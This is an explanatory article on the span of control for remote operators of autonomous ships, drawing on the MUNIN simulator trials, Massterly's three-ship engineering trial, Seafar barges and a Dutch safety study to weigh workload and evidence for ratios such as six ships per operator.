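# How many autonomous ships can one remote operator supervise? Workload and span of control

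## What a remote operator of several ships does

An autonomous ship is a vessel whose automation can run navigation, machinery or other processes without human help for at least part of a voyage. Regulators call these vessels Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS). In *Towards approval of autonomous ship systems by their operational envelope*, Rødseth, Wennersberg and Nordahl (2021) expect larger autonomous ships to routinely need supervision and assistance from shore. People monitor the ships and, if necessary, control them from a remote operation centre (ROC), which older sources call a shore control centre. A remote operator is the person in the centre responsible for one or more ships during a watch. The number of ships assigned to the operator at a given time is the vessel-per-operator ratio, or span of control.

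Remote supervision of several cargo ships by one navigator still exists mainly in designs and simulator trials. MUNIN, a European Union project that ran from 2012 to 2015, designed a shore centre for uncrewed bulk carriers on deep-sea voyages and tested a prototype with simulated ships. A working centre now exists in Horten, Norway, where the company Massterly looks after the container ship *Yara Birkeland* and the grocery group ASKO's two cargo vessels, *Marit* and *Therese*. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF reports in *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* that one chief engineer ashore oversees all three ships, but that the navigators and captains can't move ashore until this is approved. Remote operation of small survey and patrol craft is further along. In MarineLink's *Operating Without People at Sea Doesn’t Mean Operating Without People*, the survey company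 Ocean Infinity describes several uncrewed vessels working in the Middle East under one onshore centre.

### One watch

In the MUNIN design described in *Final Report* (MacKinnon, Man and Baldauf, 2015), one operator supervises six ships from a desk with six displays. These show a dashboard for the selected ship, an electronic sea chart, a conning display, a radar screen, a weather chart and an overview of all six ships. For most of an ocean crossing, each ship follows its voyage plan and sends regular updates while the operator cycles through the dashboards. Each dashboard has nine panels, including sailing, observations and security, and each panel has a coloured flag. That makes 54 flags for six ships, all of which should be green on a quiet watch.

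A yellow or red flag means that the ship has met a situation that its automation cannot resolve or that needs a person's approval. The operator has to check a yellow flag, and has to investigate a red one and act at once. In one of MacKinnon and colleagues' scenarios, an engine's injection pump fails and a yellow message appears. The operator acknowledges it and brings in the centre's engineer, who analyses the fault, plans the maintenance and advises the captain. The captain then decides what to do, and the operator carries out the decision. A red flag appears when another ship fails to give way as the collision regulations require. The operator then assesses the encounter with the supervisor and, if necessary, takes control of the uncrewed ship.

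An operator who calls a colleague for help is not free straight away. The supervisor can move work between desks, but the captain and the engineer do not know what has happened on the ship in the last few hours, so the operator has to tell them what he or she has learned while monitoring. Under the *RO Role Descriptor* from Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency (MCA), remote operators can also ask engineers, technicians or other specialists for help during a watch. SINTEF describes a newer arrangement, developed by Kongsberg Maritime, in which the crew ashore normally sees only the most critical information. When one ship runs into difficulty, the screens switch to a full view of that ship. If several ships have problems at the same time, another crew takes over responsibility.

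Rødseth and colleagues describe the timing of a request with two quantities. The maximum response time, $T_{MR}$, is the longest the operator may need to reach the controls, understand the situation and be ready to act. The response deadline, $T_{DL}$, is the shortest time for which the automation can keep the ship safe by itself. An operator can safely be away from the controls only while

$$T_{DL} > T_{MR}.$$

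Rough estimates of the response time are one minute for someone who is awake but busy with another task, and 20 minutes for a crew member who is asleep. If nobody takes over before the deadline, the ship goes into a "minimum risk condition", for example by stopping and holding its position.

One minute seems optimistic for an operator with several ships, who may be busy with a close encounter involving another ship. In *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, Porathe (2023) asks whether designers should allow six seconds or six minutes for a hand-over. He writes that there is no exact answer, but that an operator who has been busy with another vessel for some time is more likely to need minutes. He proposes a special screen that opens with the alarm and shows what has gone wrong, what the automation will do about it, how long remains before it acts, and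 which other actions the operator could choose.

Once the problem is over, the operator goes back to the other ships and has to check traffic, weather and flags again. The operator's last picture of each one is out of date, because a ship at 12 knots covers four nautical miles in 20 minutes. *Intelligent Operator Support Concepts for Shore Control Centers* (2022), by researchers at the Dutch organisation TNO, treats this as a permanent feature of the job, with awareness of each ship rising and falling as attention moves between them. At the end of the watch, the operator hands the whole group of ships to the next operator. The MCA's *MGN 703*, a guidance note on remotely operated vessels, includes overlapping watches among its provisions to give the outgoing operator time for a full briefing.

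### Supervision and remote control

Supervision means watching a ship that steers itself and intervening when needed. Rødseth (2014), in *Control centre for unmanned ships*, set out how MUNIN divided the work. Two of its modes are supervision. In "autonomous execution" the ship follows its voyage plan and the centre monitors its status. In "autonomous control" the automation adapts the plan to a known type of event, and the operator may have to acknowledge the change. In remote control, by contrast, the operator steers the ship over a direct link, as if from its bridge. In a fail-to-safe mode without communication, the automation keeps the ship safe and running for as long as possible while the centre plans a recovery.

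A ratio of ships to operators that works for supervision may be impossible for remote control, because the deadlines differ. If a supervised ship has a deadline of ten minutes, its operator can spend some of those minutes on another ship. A ship under direct manual control has a deadline of zero, so its operator must respond almost instantly, which nobody can do for two ships at once. Porathe, who worked on MUNIN, recalls that the project envisaged six ships per operator on the open ocean, fewer in complex waters and probably only one during mooring. For precise manoeuvres, the MUNIN operator and captain would even leave the desk for a separate "situation handling room", so somebody else would have to watch the other five ships.

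The boundary between monitoring and control is less sharp when the operator gives orders instead of steering. Porathe doubts that people who have not handled a ship for years could do so manually from shore. He suggests that they set a heading and speed, or drag a waypoint on the chart, and let the automation carry out the manoeuvre. An operator who works this way can look away from that ship sooner. *Identification of Competences for MASS Operators in Remote Operation Centres* (Jung, Harre and colleagues, 2023), a study for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA), still separates the two jobs. Its competence tables, in EMSA's *CMOROC Appendix E*, assign monitoring to a Remote Navigator and direct control to a Remote Senior Navigator. Under this division, a navigator whose ship needs steering has to hand it to a senior navigator, so the number of ships each navigator can monitor depends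 on whether a senior navigator is free.

### Workload, awareness and the loop

Workload is the demand a task makes on an operator relative to the operator's capacity, so the same task can be light or heavy. Answering a radio call from a passing ship takes little effort when all six ships are alone on the ocean, but much more when one ship is navigating among fishing boats and another has a red engine flag. For trials in May 2015, MacKinnon and colleagues built roughly similar scenarios, with simultaneous alarms on more than one ship and radio calls as a distraction.

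Underload is demand so low that attention and readiness to act decline. An operator whose ships have shown only green flags for three nights may acknowledge a yellow one without reading it properly. Writing in the German shipping journal Hansa, Porathe expects boredom to be the greater risk once the automation is mature, with a sudden excess of information when something goes wrong. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch has a similar worry about officers on conventional bridges. In its annual report of July 2025, it noted that people make poor monitors and find other things to do if under-stimulated, according to MarineLink's *Tech Talk* (2026).

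In 1995, the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley published a definition of situation awareness with three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Suppose a radar contact appears on a ship's port bow. The operator perceives it by noting its bearing and speed, and understands it by recognizing that the other ship has to give way but has not begun to. The operator anticipates by working out that the two ships will pass dangerously close in 12 minutes unless one of them turns. An operator of several ships needs to maintain this awareness separately for each, and may have excellent awareness of the first ship's situation while missing a contact near the second.

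An operator who has lost track of what the automation is doing is out of the loop, and is then slow to notice or correct a failure. Porathe's account of the cruise ship *Viking Sky* shows how this can happen even with engineers on board. On the morning of 23 March 2019, off the Norwegian coast, engineers in the control room acknowledged 18 alarms for low lubricating oil in the diesel generators, each of which cleared within seconds. In the early afternoon, in a storm close to a rocky shore, the automation began to shut the generators down to protect them. At 13:58 the ship lost all power and propulsion with 1,373 people aboard, and it came within a ship's length of grounding. Porathe, who worked from an interim investigation report, presumes that the engineers did not realise the warnings could end in a shutdown, and he faults a design that gave them no chance to defer it. The engineers had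 only one ship to watch, whereas a remote operator supervising six ships might receive the same 18 alarms mixed in with messages from the other five.

### What automation leaves to people

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explained why better automation does not simply make the operator's job easier. Bainbridge argued that designers who regard people as unreliable try to remove them from the system, but still leave them the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. The operator has to monitor the automatic system and, if it fails, take over or call someone more experienced. Automation also removes the easy, frequent work that gave operators the practice they needed to manage the hard work.

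Bainbridge argued that manual skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is wrong and the process needs unusual handling, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. Calling a supervisor does not solve this if the supervisor is also out of practice. Operators also need time to learn the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators in process plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over in a hurry acts on minimal information.

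Bainbridge wrote about process plants, with examples from aircraft, and offered no measurements from ships, but it is easy to imagine her argument applying to a ROC. In *Human-Automation Interaction for Autonomous Ships*, Porathe asks how long an experienced deck officer ashore will take to forget how a big ship behaves in heavy seas. Supervising several ships could help a little, since Bainbridge acknowledged that frequent alarms give people practice, and six ships should produce more requests than one. But the operator would know less about each ship when responding to its requests. Bainbridge also concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely intervene, may need the greatest investment in training, which could reduce the savings from automation.

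### Why one person and several ships

Moving watchkeepers ashore reduces the number needed only if each one supervises more than one ship, so owners have a strong interest in reaching that point. Assigning two ships to each operator halves the number of people on watch, and assigning three cuts it by two thirds, but going from three to six removes only another sixth of the original number. Recruitment matters as well as wages. SINTEF cites a 2021 industry forecast of a shortage of about 89,000 officers by 2026, and hopes that shore work, which fits better with family life, will attract more people. Kongsberg Maritime argues for starting with the chief engineer, whose work on board already consists largely of monitoring automation. Passenger ferry companies have the same incentive. *Challenges and opportunities in remote operations of automated passenger ferries* links the 2023 launch of the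 autonomous ferry *Estelle* in Stockholm to a need for a centre where fewer people could manage several vessels at lower cost.

Compared with cars and drones, ships have some features that favour a high ratio of ships to operators and others that weigh against it. Rødseth and colleagues point out that most merchant ships move slowly and have room to manoeuvre, which gives an operator time to understand a problem before acting. Ships are also valuable enough, and can do enough damage, to make it worthwhile to pay for people ashore. But automation cannot reliably predict what a human at the helm of another ship will do, so the operator has to handle the difficult encounters. Voyages last days or weeks, long enough for operators to get bored, and a ship in trouble cannot pull over like a car or land like a drone, because it drifts once its engine stops. Near port, little of the spare time and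 space remains. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on MUNIN, the project envisaged autonomous operation only on the deep-sea leg and left congested waters and the approach to a crew on board. A ratio that works in mid-ocean is therefore a poor guide to what will work at a harbour entrance, and one that works for small drones may be a poor guide to either.

Planners of ROCs take three broad approaches to the ratio of ships to operators. MUNIN's designers worked with a fixed number of about six ships per operator in open water. Massterly is adding one ship at a time, so far only for engineering supervision, with bridge crews still aboard. It reached one vessel in July 2025 and two in October 2025, then started a three-vessel trial in February 2026, according to Workboat365's *Massterly Reaches Three-Vessel Remote Supervision Milestone*. The TNO researchers propose that several operators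 share a whole fleet, with an algorithm that allocates tasks to match each person's mental capacity.

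## The case for about six ships per operator

MUNIN's designers thought one person could supervise six uncrewed bulk carriers in mid-ocean, assuming technology far more mature than the prototypes they built. The case for six is quite strong under those conditions, but the project adopted the number before testing it. In March 2014, six months before the first simulator trial, Rødseth listed one operator per six vessels under the heading "Assumptions". The project then set out to test whether an operator could cope.

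### Why six ships might be manageable

The argument starts with how rarely the ships should need an operator's help. MUNIN's designers expected to need unplanned help only once per 1,000 hours, according to the project summary on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database. They gave each ship an automatic lookout that combines radar, cameras and the identification signals of other vessels, a navigation system that changes the route to avoid traffic or bad weather, and an engine controller that detects failures and starts countermeasures. They also added spare machinery, including a pump jet to propel the ship if its single main engine fails, so that a breakdown would not immediately become an emergency.

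If that rate applies to each ship, an operator with six ships would get an unplanned request about every 167 hours, or about once every 21 eight-hour watches. If each request takes an hour to handle and requests are independent, the chance that one of the other five ships also needs help during that hour is only about 0.5%.

The open ocean also gives the operator time. One of MUNIN's hypotheses was that an operator could grasp the situation and take evasive action when another ship was four nautical miles away. Two ships meeting head-on at 12 knots each take ten minutes to close that distance. Ten minutes is comfortable for an operator who needs one minute to respond, but much less so for one who must first finish dealing with another ship. Such encounters should be rare in mid-ocean, and because a crew is on board in congested waters, the operator never has to supervise six ships in heavy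 traffic.

Planned work takes up more of the operator's time than unplanned requests. The operator handles communication with other ships and services ashore, and always has to help when a crew releases a ship to sail by itself and when another crew takes it back. Six ships on two-week crossings would produce up to six of these handovers a week, compared with one unplanned request. But the centre knows roughly when each handover will happen and can avoid scheduling two at the same time.

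In quiet hours, the operator was meant to spend five minutes actively checking each ship, then 30 minutes passively monitoring all six. A full round takes an hour, half of which is slack. This schedule is probably the best reason for a number near six, because the assumed rate of unplanned requests would allow many more ships. With 12 ships, the five-minute checks would fill the whole hour. Even with six, a ship moving at 12 knots sails 12 nautical miles between checks, and the operator depends on the automation to report any trouble.

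This case depends on each future ship needing help only once every 1,000 hours, which was presumed rather than measured. If each ship instead needed help every ten hours, the operator would get a request every 100 minutes, even in empty water. The chance of a second request during an hour spent on the first would rise from 0.5% to about 40%.

### The desk and the team

An operator also needs to take in the state of six ships quickly. MacKinnon and colleagues drew on the experience of six nautical officers to identify 145 items of information for each ship. That makes 870 items for six ships, more than anyone can follow continuously. The dashboards therefore sort the items into the nine flagged panels, and the operator opens the layers underneath when a flag changes. A ring of circles beside each dashboard shows which mode the ship is in. As long as everything is green, six ships should take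 little more effort to scan than two or three.

Behind the operator stands a team. Rødseth's list of assumptions also covered the rest of the centre:

| Post or facility | Assumed provision |
|---|---|
| Operator | 1 per 6 ships |
| Supervisor | 1 per 30 ships (5 operators) |
| Captain | 1 per 30 ships |
| Engineer | 1 per 30 ships |
| Relief operator, with a desk for 6 ships | 1 per 30 ships |
| Situation room | 1 per 30 ships |
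| Shore control centre | 1 per 100 ships |

The safety of the ratio depends heavily on the relief operator, who can take over an operator's other five ships when that operator and the captain go to the situation room to manoeuvre one. This works for one such emergency among 30 ships. If a second ship needs precise manoeuvring at the same time, there is no second room, captain or relief operator, and the supervisor has to spread the remaining ships among operators who already have six each.

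If all these posts are staffed on every watch, 30 ships need five operators and four other people, which is 3.3 ships for each of the nine people on watch. MUNIN proposed six ships per operator only with these colleagues available to help, so anyone who cites it in support of that ratio should include them.

### What the ratio does for the cost case

Kretschmann, Rødseth and colleagues (2015), in *Quantitative assessment*, compared an autonomous bulk carrier with a conventional one over 25 years. They subtracted the extra investment in the ship and the cost of new services ashore and in port from the savings on crew and fuel. In their base scenario, the autonomous ship is US$7 million better in expected present value, although they stress that the uncertainty is high. The ratio of ships to operators affects the cost because it determines how many people the shore centre has to employ.

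A rough calculation suggests that the case for removing the crew does not depend on reaching six ships per operator. If keeping one post filled around the clock takes five employees, allowing for days off and leave, the nine posts needed for 30 ships at six ships per operator require 45 employees, or 1.5 per ship. With three ships per operator and the other posts unchanged, the centre needs 14 posts and 70 employees, or 2.3 per ship. Both figures are small next to the crew of about 20 on a conventional bulk carrier. At US$100,000 a year each, the additional staff would cost about US$2 million per ship over 25 years before discounting. That would noticeably reduce the US$7 million but not eliminate it.

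Other assumptions could matter as much. Part of the gain comes from redesigning the ship, and Kretschmann and colleagues considered savings such as lower air resistance and less electricity use without a crew. The base scenario also assumes that the problem of running engines unattended on heavy fuel oil will be solved. Marine gas oil, a cleaner alternative, cost 60% to 100% more, according to the project summary. An owner worried about the return on investment therefore has good reason to examine fuel costs before pressing for a sixth ship per operator.

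### The trials at Warnemünde

MUNIN's researchers held two rounds of simulator trials at Warnemünde in Germany, on 2–3 September 2014 and 18–20 February 2015. They wanted to know whether an operator could use the system to manage a single event on one identified ship. Besides the injection pump failure and the ship that fails to give way, the scenarios included a second engine fault, a precise manoeuvre through a channel and a rendezvous with a boarding crew. In another scenario, the uncrewed ship had to give way, and the operator monitored the automatic manoeuvre until the danger had passed.

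*From desk to field* (Man, Lundh and colleagues, 2015) describes two days of these trials, which suggests that it covers the September round. The participants were four master mariners and one ship's engineer, with an average of ten years at sea. Each had about two hours of preparation, roughly half of it individual practice. They took turns as operator and captain while a member of the project played the supervisor. There were five scenarios, including one in which the ship's weather routing failed in heavy weather. Each scenario had one person in the operator's chair, so the result for collision avoidance, for example, depends on how one mariner handled one encounter.

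In the trials, alarms sometimes failed to appear when they should have. The video showed one operator missing an alarm while busy with several tasks and focused too narrowly on part of the display. Participants thought they would probably miss alarms that had no sound. Other alarms came late because the researchers had set the thresholds badly, which left the operators little time to react and put them under severe stress. One participant said that "the system creates panic".

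Calling a colleague did not always help either. In the engine scenarios, the operator soon realised that the problem needed an engineer and asked for one. In the collision scenario, the operator believed he could solve the problem himself and admitted afterwards, "I called the captain late". There was no rule about when he had to call. The captain arrived knowing nothing about the situation but was supposed to make the final decision, and Man and colleagues concluded that this made the captain the weakest link in the team's awareness. This is a problem for the six-ship argument, which relies on colleagues to handle the difficult cases. An operator who calls late may use up most of the ten minutes available on the open ocean.

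Many of these faults could fairly be blamed on MUNIN's unfinished prototype. Some software modules were still under development, and it is not hard to add a sound to an alarm or change a threshold. The trials also don't show that supervising six ships caused the mistakes, since nobody ran the same scenarios with one ship. I would put more weight on the design of the flags, because a green flag looks the same whether a value is steady or drifting towards its limit. Man and colleagues recommended alarms that show which way an event is developing, and argued that operators ashore need earlier warnings than a crew on the bridge, who can feel the waves and hear the engine.

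### The pressure test at Chalmers

The first two rounds did not test what happens when two things go wrong at once. The researchers noticed this gap during the project and added an unplanned third round, held at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg on 19–21 May 2015. This round, which MacKinnon and colleagues call the pressure test, tested the hypothesis that one operator could monitor six ships with adequate control, awareness and workload "even if two events occur at the same time".

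The test had six scenarios. In three of them, a single ship had several yellow flags, several red flags or a mixture of both. The other three repeated these combinations with two ships. The events included false alarms, deviations and unidentified objects, in addition to the distracting radio calls. The other four ships had no flags in any scenario, so the hardest scenario involved problems on two of the six ships.

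MacKinnon and colleagues do not state how many people took part in the pressure test, but there may have been six. Man (2019), in *Towards a Pluralistic Epistemology*, describes a MUNIN trial in which six men each supervised six simulated ships, also published as *Human factor issues during remote ship monitoring tasks* (Man, Weber and colleagues, 2018). Both trials lasted three days, combined false alarms with secondary tasks, and used questionnaires from the same awareness scale. However, the trial Man describes had four scenarios instead of six, and his account of the procedure gives no date, so the match is likely but not certain. It is safer to treat the two accounts as one study, because treating them as separate could count the same six people twice.

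Man describes the main task as avoiding collisions by finding and identifying other traffic on radar and through its identification signals. A researcher lit up the alarm panels by hand at planned moments. Each participant went through all four scenarios in random order, and each run lasted 20 to 30 minutes. That is long enough to see how someone handles a burst of alarms, but only a small fraction of a watch.

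The reported results are mixed. MacKinnon and colleagues found that participants generally performed well on the parallel tasks and drew on their experience at sea to decide what to do first. When participants rated the situation on ten dimensions, concentration scored highest and variability lowest. Familiarity also scored fairly high, which MacKinnon and colleagues took as a sign that people could learn the job quickly. But parallel events demanded more attention, and the researchers warned that more complex ones might still overload an operator. Man and colleagues put more emphasis on the difficulties, including slow decisions, limits on what operators could perceive, and automation bias (trusting an automatic system too readily).

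Both findings can be true, since an operator may deal with every alarm but take too long over some. The ratings cannot show how serious the delays were. Man notes a common criticism of the scale, that people with poor awareness do not necessarily know it is poor. An operator who never noticed a contact near the fourth ship could honestly report having the situation under control.

### A hypothesis that "cannot be declined"

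MacKinnon and colleagues concluded that the tests were mostly successful and that the six-ship hypothesis "cannot be declined". Their detailed results are more cautious. They list four hypotheses about the shore centre as "not declined". These cover the release of a ship, its return to a crew, evasive manoeuvres and engine faults. They rate the hypothesis about two simultaneous events as inconclusive because of limited data analysis, and only "provisionally" not declined. This hypothesis matters most for the ratio, since an operator who only ever has to deal with one event at a time could supervise a great many ships.

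Failing to reject a claim is weak support for it when the trial is too small to detect a serious problem. Suppose that $n$ operators each attempt a task once and all of them succeed. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For six operators, this gives 39%, so even if all six performed perfectly, more than a third of operators could still fail when using the system. Counting all 24 runs in Man's account as independent lowers the figure to 12%, but this is generous because the same people repeated the task. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 runs without a failure. Man acknowledges that statistical significance was difficult to achieve in his studies because simulators and professional mariners were available only around scheduled project milestones.

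A larger trial would also have needed a clearer definition of success. MacKinnon and colleagues do not give a threshold at which workload stops being "adequate", such as a maximum time to acknowledge a red flag or a number of missed contacts. Without one, it is hard to tell what result would have led them to reject six ships. They did reject their hypothesis about the remote manoeuvring system, whose operators were not familiar enough with how the ship handled and had only limited functions available. That failure matters for the ratio too, because a manoeuvre that takes longer than planned keeps an operator and the captain away from the other ships for longer.

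The researchers nevertheless remained confident that their system allowed safe monitoring of six ships. The trials support the more modest conclusion that experienced mariners could work with a six-ship desk for short periods and deal with many of the problems put to them. This fits the researchers' own rating of the shore centre at technology readiness level 3, experimental proof of concept. The trials could not show whether six is better or worse than four or eight, because every operator had six ships. That would have required running the same scenarios with different numbers of ships, as other researchers later did with one, three and six.

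## The case for adding one ship at a time

A company can give an operator one ship, measure the workload, and add a second ship only if the first has gone well. Massterly is doing this with the work of the ship's engineer. The best argument for this approach is that nobody knows how much help an autonomous ship will need until one is in service. MUNIN's designers instead chose a ratio first and then looked for evidence that it would work.

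### What the first ship can show

One ship in service is enough to test MUNIN's presumed rate of one unplanned request per 1,000 hours. If the ship actually needs help every ten hours, six weeks of continuous sailing will produce about 100 requests, which is plenty to estimate how often they come and how long each takes to resolve. A quieter ship takes longer to assess. If it sails for $T$ hours without a single request, the highest rate still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, is about

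$$\lambda_{\max} = \frac{3}{T}.$$

It therefore takes 3,000 hours, or about four months of continuous sailing, to show that requests come no more often than once per 1,000 hours. Waiting for this result means giving up four months of savings on wages, but an owner who starts with six ships may have five of them unattended when the estimate proves wrong.

Some of the demand on an operator comes from faults that a planner would be unlikely to put in a simulator. *Human Factors Challenges in Future Remote Operations for Electrified Short-Sea Ro-Ro Ferries* (Man and Persson, 2026) reports that engineers on one hybrid ferry estimated that nearly half of all alarms were false, mainly because battery sensors failed. It is much better to fix those sensors while the operator is supervising one ferry than when they are supervising four.

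Adding a second ship probably changes the operator's job more than adding any later one. An operator with one ship can stay with a problem until it is solved, but an operator with two has to decide when to leave one ship for the other. With two ships, a bad decision leaves only one unattended.

Crews and procedures also need time to adapt. Frikk Sandvik, who coordinates Massterly's project, told Workboat365 he had expected the project to be all about technology, but the real work was "changing mindsets, procedures, and how sea and shore teams trust each other". Starting with one ship lets people correct a bad procedure before they depend on it for a whole fleet.

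### Massterly's three steps

Kongsberg Maritime (2024), which co-owns Massterly with the shipping group Wilhelmsen, announced in June 2024 that it had approval in principle to move the chief engineer's role ashore. DNV, a classification society that checks ships against technical standards, gave the approval. Pål André Eriksen, who heads Kongsberg's remote and autonomous business, said the company has to move toward uncrewed ships in increments, proving each one before the next. DNV's Jarle Coll Blomhoff called remote machinery support a natural first step.

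Only engineering duties have moved ashore. According to Kongsberg Maritime, the engineer in Horten can monitor and control the power management system, the ballast water system and the deck machinery of *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Therese*. The master and navigator remain on board, in constant contact by radio and closed-circuit television.

Kongsberg expected full approval before the end of 2024, after a summer of tests, but progress was slower. RINA's *Shifting the chief engineer role from ship to shore* reported that full approval would follow a two-year trial overseen by DNV and the Norwegian Maritime Authority. Massterly launched the project, called Chief-to-Shore, in November 2024 and took eight months to obtain approval for one ship. It took three more months to reach two ships per operator, and another four to begin the trial with three. This suggests that much of the work went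 into the first ship, although the authorities may also have handled some applications faster than others.

The saving in people has been small so far. The three ships began with crews of five or six, according to the Norwegian shipping magazine Skipsrevyen, and were down to three after Massterly automated much of the work around arrival and departure. Kongsberg's *The first electric autonomous ship ever* gives the same figure for *Yara Birkeland*, with two expected once the technician moves ashore. In July 2026, Krogness, in *Autonomous Technology Makes it Possible to be a Mariner*, reported two people aboard *Marit*, which was still awaiting final approval to sail without a crew. If each ship goes from three people to two, and one technician ashore serves them all, the numbers on watch are:

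| Ships per technician | Reached | On watch before | On watch after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | July 2025 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | October 2025 | 6 | 5 |
| 3 | February 2026 (trial) | 9 | 7 |

The first step does not reduce the number of people needed, but with three ships the number falls from nine to seven. Most of the potential reduction depends on moving the bridge crews ashore, which Massterly has not yet done.

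The trial therefore does not show that one navigator can supervise three crewless ships. On the first three-ship shift, the technician Kenneth Vestly worked with bridge teams who could look out of the window, walk to a pump and avoid other traffic. He said it worked because of the dialogue with the crew. A navigator with three crewless ships would have nobody aboard to ask, and a ferry crossing ahead usually leaves less time to respond than a fault in a ballast system.

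Outsiders also can't easily judge how well the engineering trial has gone. Advanced Maritime Technology Conference's *Shepherding the Fleet* (2026), the abstract of a talk that Massterly's executives were due to give in June, repeats the milestones but gives no result for three ships. Neither the abstract nor Workboat365's article gives alarm counts, response times or workload scores, or explains what Massterly had to demonstrate before each increase. Raising the ratio in steps protects the ships only if a bad result would stop the next step, so the standard for passing each step matters as much as the number of ships.

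The operator's displays are also changing along with the number of ships per operator. Massterly and Kongsberg are still working out how much detail to show, and are developing dashboards and "traffic light" displays that need little attention. If an operator gets a new display at the same time as a third ship, a good result with two ships is weaker evidence that the operator can supervise three.

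Massterly plans to move navigation ashore. Slides by its chief operating officer, Holm, in *Greener, smarter and safer shipping through autonomy* show automation replacing the lookout and helmsman, an operator replacing the officer of the watch, and a supervisor replacing the master. Ships would have to be added one at a time for navigators too, starting again from one, because the engineers' results provide little evidence about collision avoidance.

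### Barges and survey vessels

Inland shipping has much more experience with remote operation. Seafar, an Antwerp company, has logged more than 25,000 operating hours and equipped more than 55 vessels, according to *Beyond Technology* by its research manager, Kia (2026). These are the company's own figures, and they mostly concern remote control rather than supervision.

Seafar claims in *Operating vessels from shore control center* that its equipment lets one licensed operator manage several vessels at once. However, its centre in Duisburg seems to be staffed with about one skipper for each ship under way. Splash247's *Seafar starts up Germany’s first remote-controlled inland waterway shipping centre* describes three desks for skippers and one for a traffic controller, who monitors the vessels' movements and is the senior contact. A leaflet from Interreg North Sea Region, a European Union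 funding programme, likewise describes traffic controllers who manage several vessels in support of remote captains, who work at most eight hours a day. A traffic controller may therefore watch three ships at once, but each ship has its own skipper at the controls.

This arrangement can still save labour, because a remote skipper can serve several ships in turn. Panteia's *Onderzoek Afstandsbediening Binnenvaart* (2026), a study that Seafar paid for, estimates that a remote centre could bring efficiency gains for 35–45% of a skipper's working time on vessels that sail by day and 25–35% on those that sail around the clock. If the centre took over 40% of each skipper's work, and no two ships needed it at the same time, one remote skipper could serve two and a half ships. That is an upper limit, since the busy periods of different ships will sometimes coincide. Because this saving comes from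 serving ships in turn, it doesn't show how many ships one person can supervise at once.

People mostly remain aboard remotely operated ships. In 2024, SpaceDaily reported that two captains would stay on each ship during the first German tests, although the long-term aim was to eliminate the captain's role. It called four Seafar vessels in Belgium "crewless", whereas Splash247 describes the Belgian and Dutch services as using fewer crew. In the Netherlands, the shipping company Dari has eight vessels capable of full remote operation, according to Rotterdam Maritime Capital's *Remote sailing with less crew*, but that does not mean they sail without a crew.

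Uncrewed survey vessels are the main exception, and some of their operators are beginning to oversee more than one at a time, according to Marine Technology News' *Scaling the Uncrewed Fleet*. MarineLink's *OMS Group Opens Remote Operations Centre in Singapore* describes a centre where certified master mariners keep a continuous watch over long-range survey craft, but gives no ratio of vessels to mariners. Krogness reports that *Reach Remote 1*, a 24-metre vessel that surveys the seabed, needs 75% fewer crew than the large offshore ship it replaces. That saving comes from using a smaller vessel with a smaller crew, so an owner could achieve it without giving any operator a second ship.

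### The Dutch safety study

Companies have been developing remote control for barges since 2020 so that they can sail with fewer crew or for more hours, according to the Dutch Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management's *Aanbieding rapport verkenning veiligheidsaspecten op afstand bestuurd varen*. *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing* (Schipper and Hijdra, 2025) is the most detailed public assessment of remote inland navigation. Schipper and Hijdra, researchers at the Dutch maritime institute MARIN, wrote it for Rijkswaterstaat, the government agency that manages the main waterways. They broke navigation down into goals and tasks, and asked what could go wrong if a person ashore performed them while the wheelhouse was empty. They also observed remote navigation in the port of Rotterdam, once from a ship and once from the control centre, and held a meeting with shipping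 companies, pilots and inspectors.

The study lists 11 risks. The most serious is a total loss of the data connection, after which a barge with nobody in the wheelhouse could continue under power, perhaps while turning. Schipper and Hijdra conclude that a competent person must stay in the wheelhouse unless the ship can automatically hold a safe position or track for at least three minutes, long enough for the boatmaster to arrive, understand the situation and take over. The track pilots now common on barges do not meet this condition because they follow a set line without avoiding other vessels or bridges.

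Panteia accurately summarises the study as finding that remote navigation is possible and no less safe if certain conditions are met. But on a barge without such a fallback, one condition is a competent person in the wheelhouse, which removes much of the saving. Schipper and Hijdra suggest that this person might not need a full boatmaster's certificate, and recommend research into what lesser qualification would be enough.

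None of the 11 risks concerns an operator who divides attention between ships. Schipper and Hijdra assume that the remote operator has no conflicting tasks, so their study neither supports nor rejects giving one operator more than one ship. But some of their safeguards would be hard to follow while supervising a second ship. For a planned handover between ship and shore, they recommend a straight stretch of water without traffic, visibility over 1,000 metres, propulsion at zero, the rudder near its centre, and an extra lookout because the procedure distracts the operators. In an emergency on a barge without an automatic fallback, the remote operator has to keep steering until someone aboard presses a button to take control. If that takes three minutes, a second barge under the same operator would have nobody at its controls during that time.

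The study has little operating data, as Schipper and Hijdra acknowledge. The data come from one 95.6-metre freighter on the Rhine between September 2024 and March 2025, and cover 14 handovers and seven hours of remote control. Six of the handovers appeared to be short system tests, and the others showed no sign of a navigational emergency in the minutes before or after. Even if all seven hours had passed without a problem, the formula above would rule out only rates higher than one problem every 2.3 hours. A published count of requests and incidents over Seafar's 25,000 hours would be far more useful.

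The freighter's alarm log also shows what a company can learn from a single ship. Over the five months, it recorded 987,335 messages about a lost connection to a network device, more than four a minute on average. The log does not show how many messages reached an operator, and most were probably trivial. But an owner would want to find the cause, or hide the messages, before connecting a second ship to the same desk.

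### What ferry operators worry about

Man and Persson, of the technology company ABB, gathered the views of 44 maritime professionals through interviews and visits to Nordic ferries and shore centres. One ferry operator envisaged two navigators and one engineer for four to six ferries. That is two to three ferries per navigator, or at most two per person if the engineer is counted, well below MUNIN's six ships per operator.

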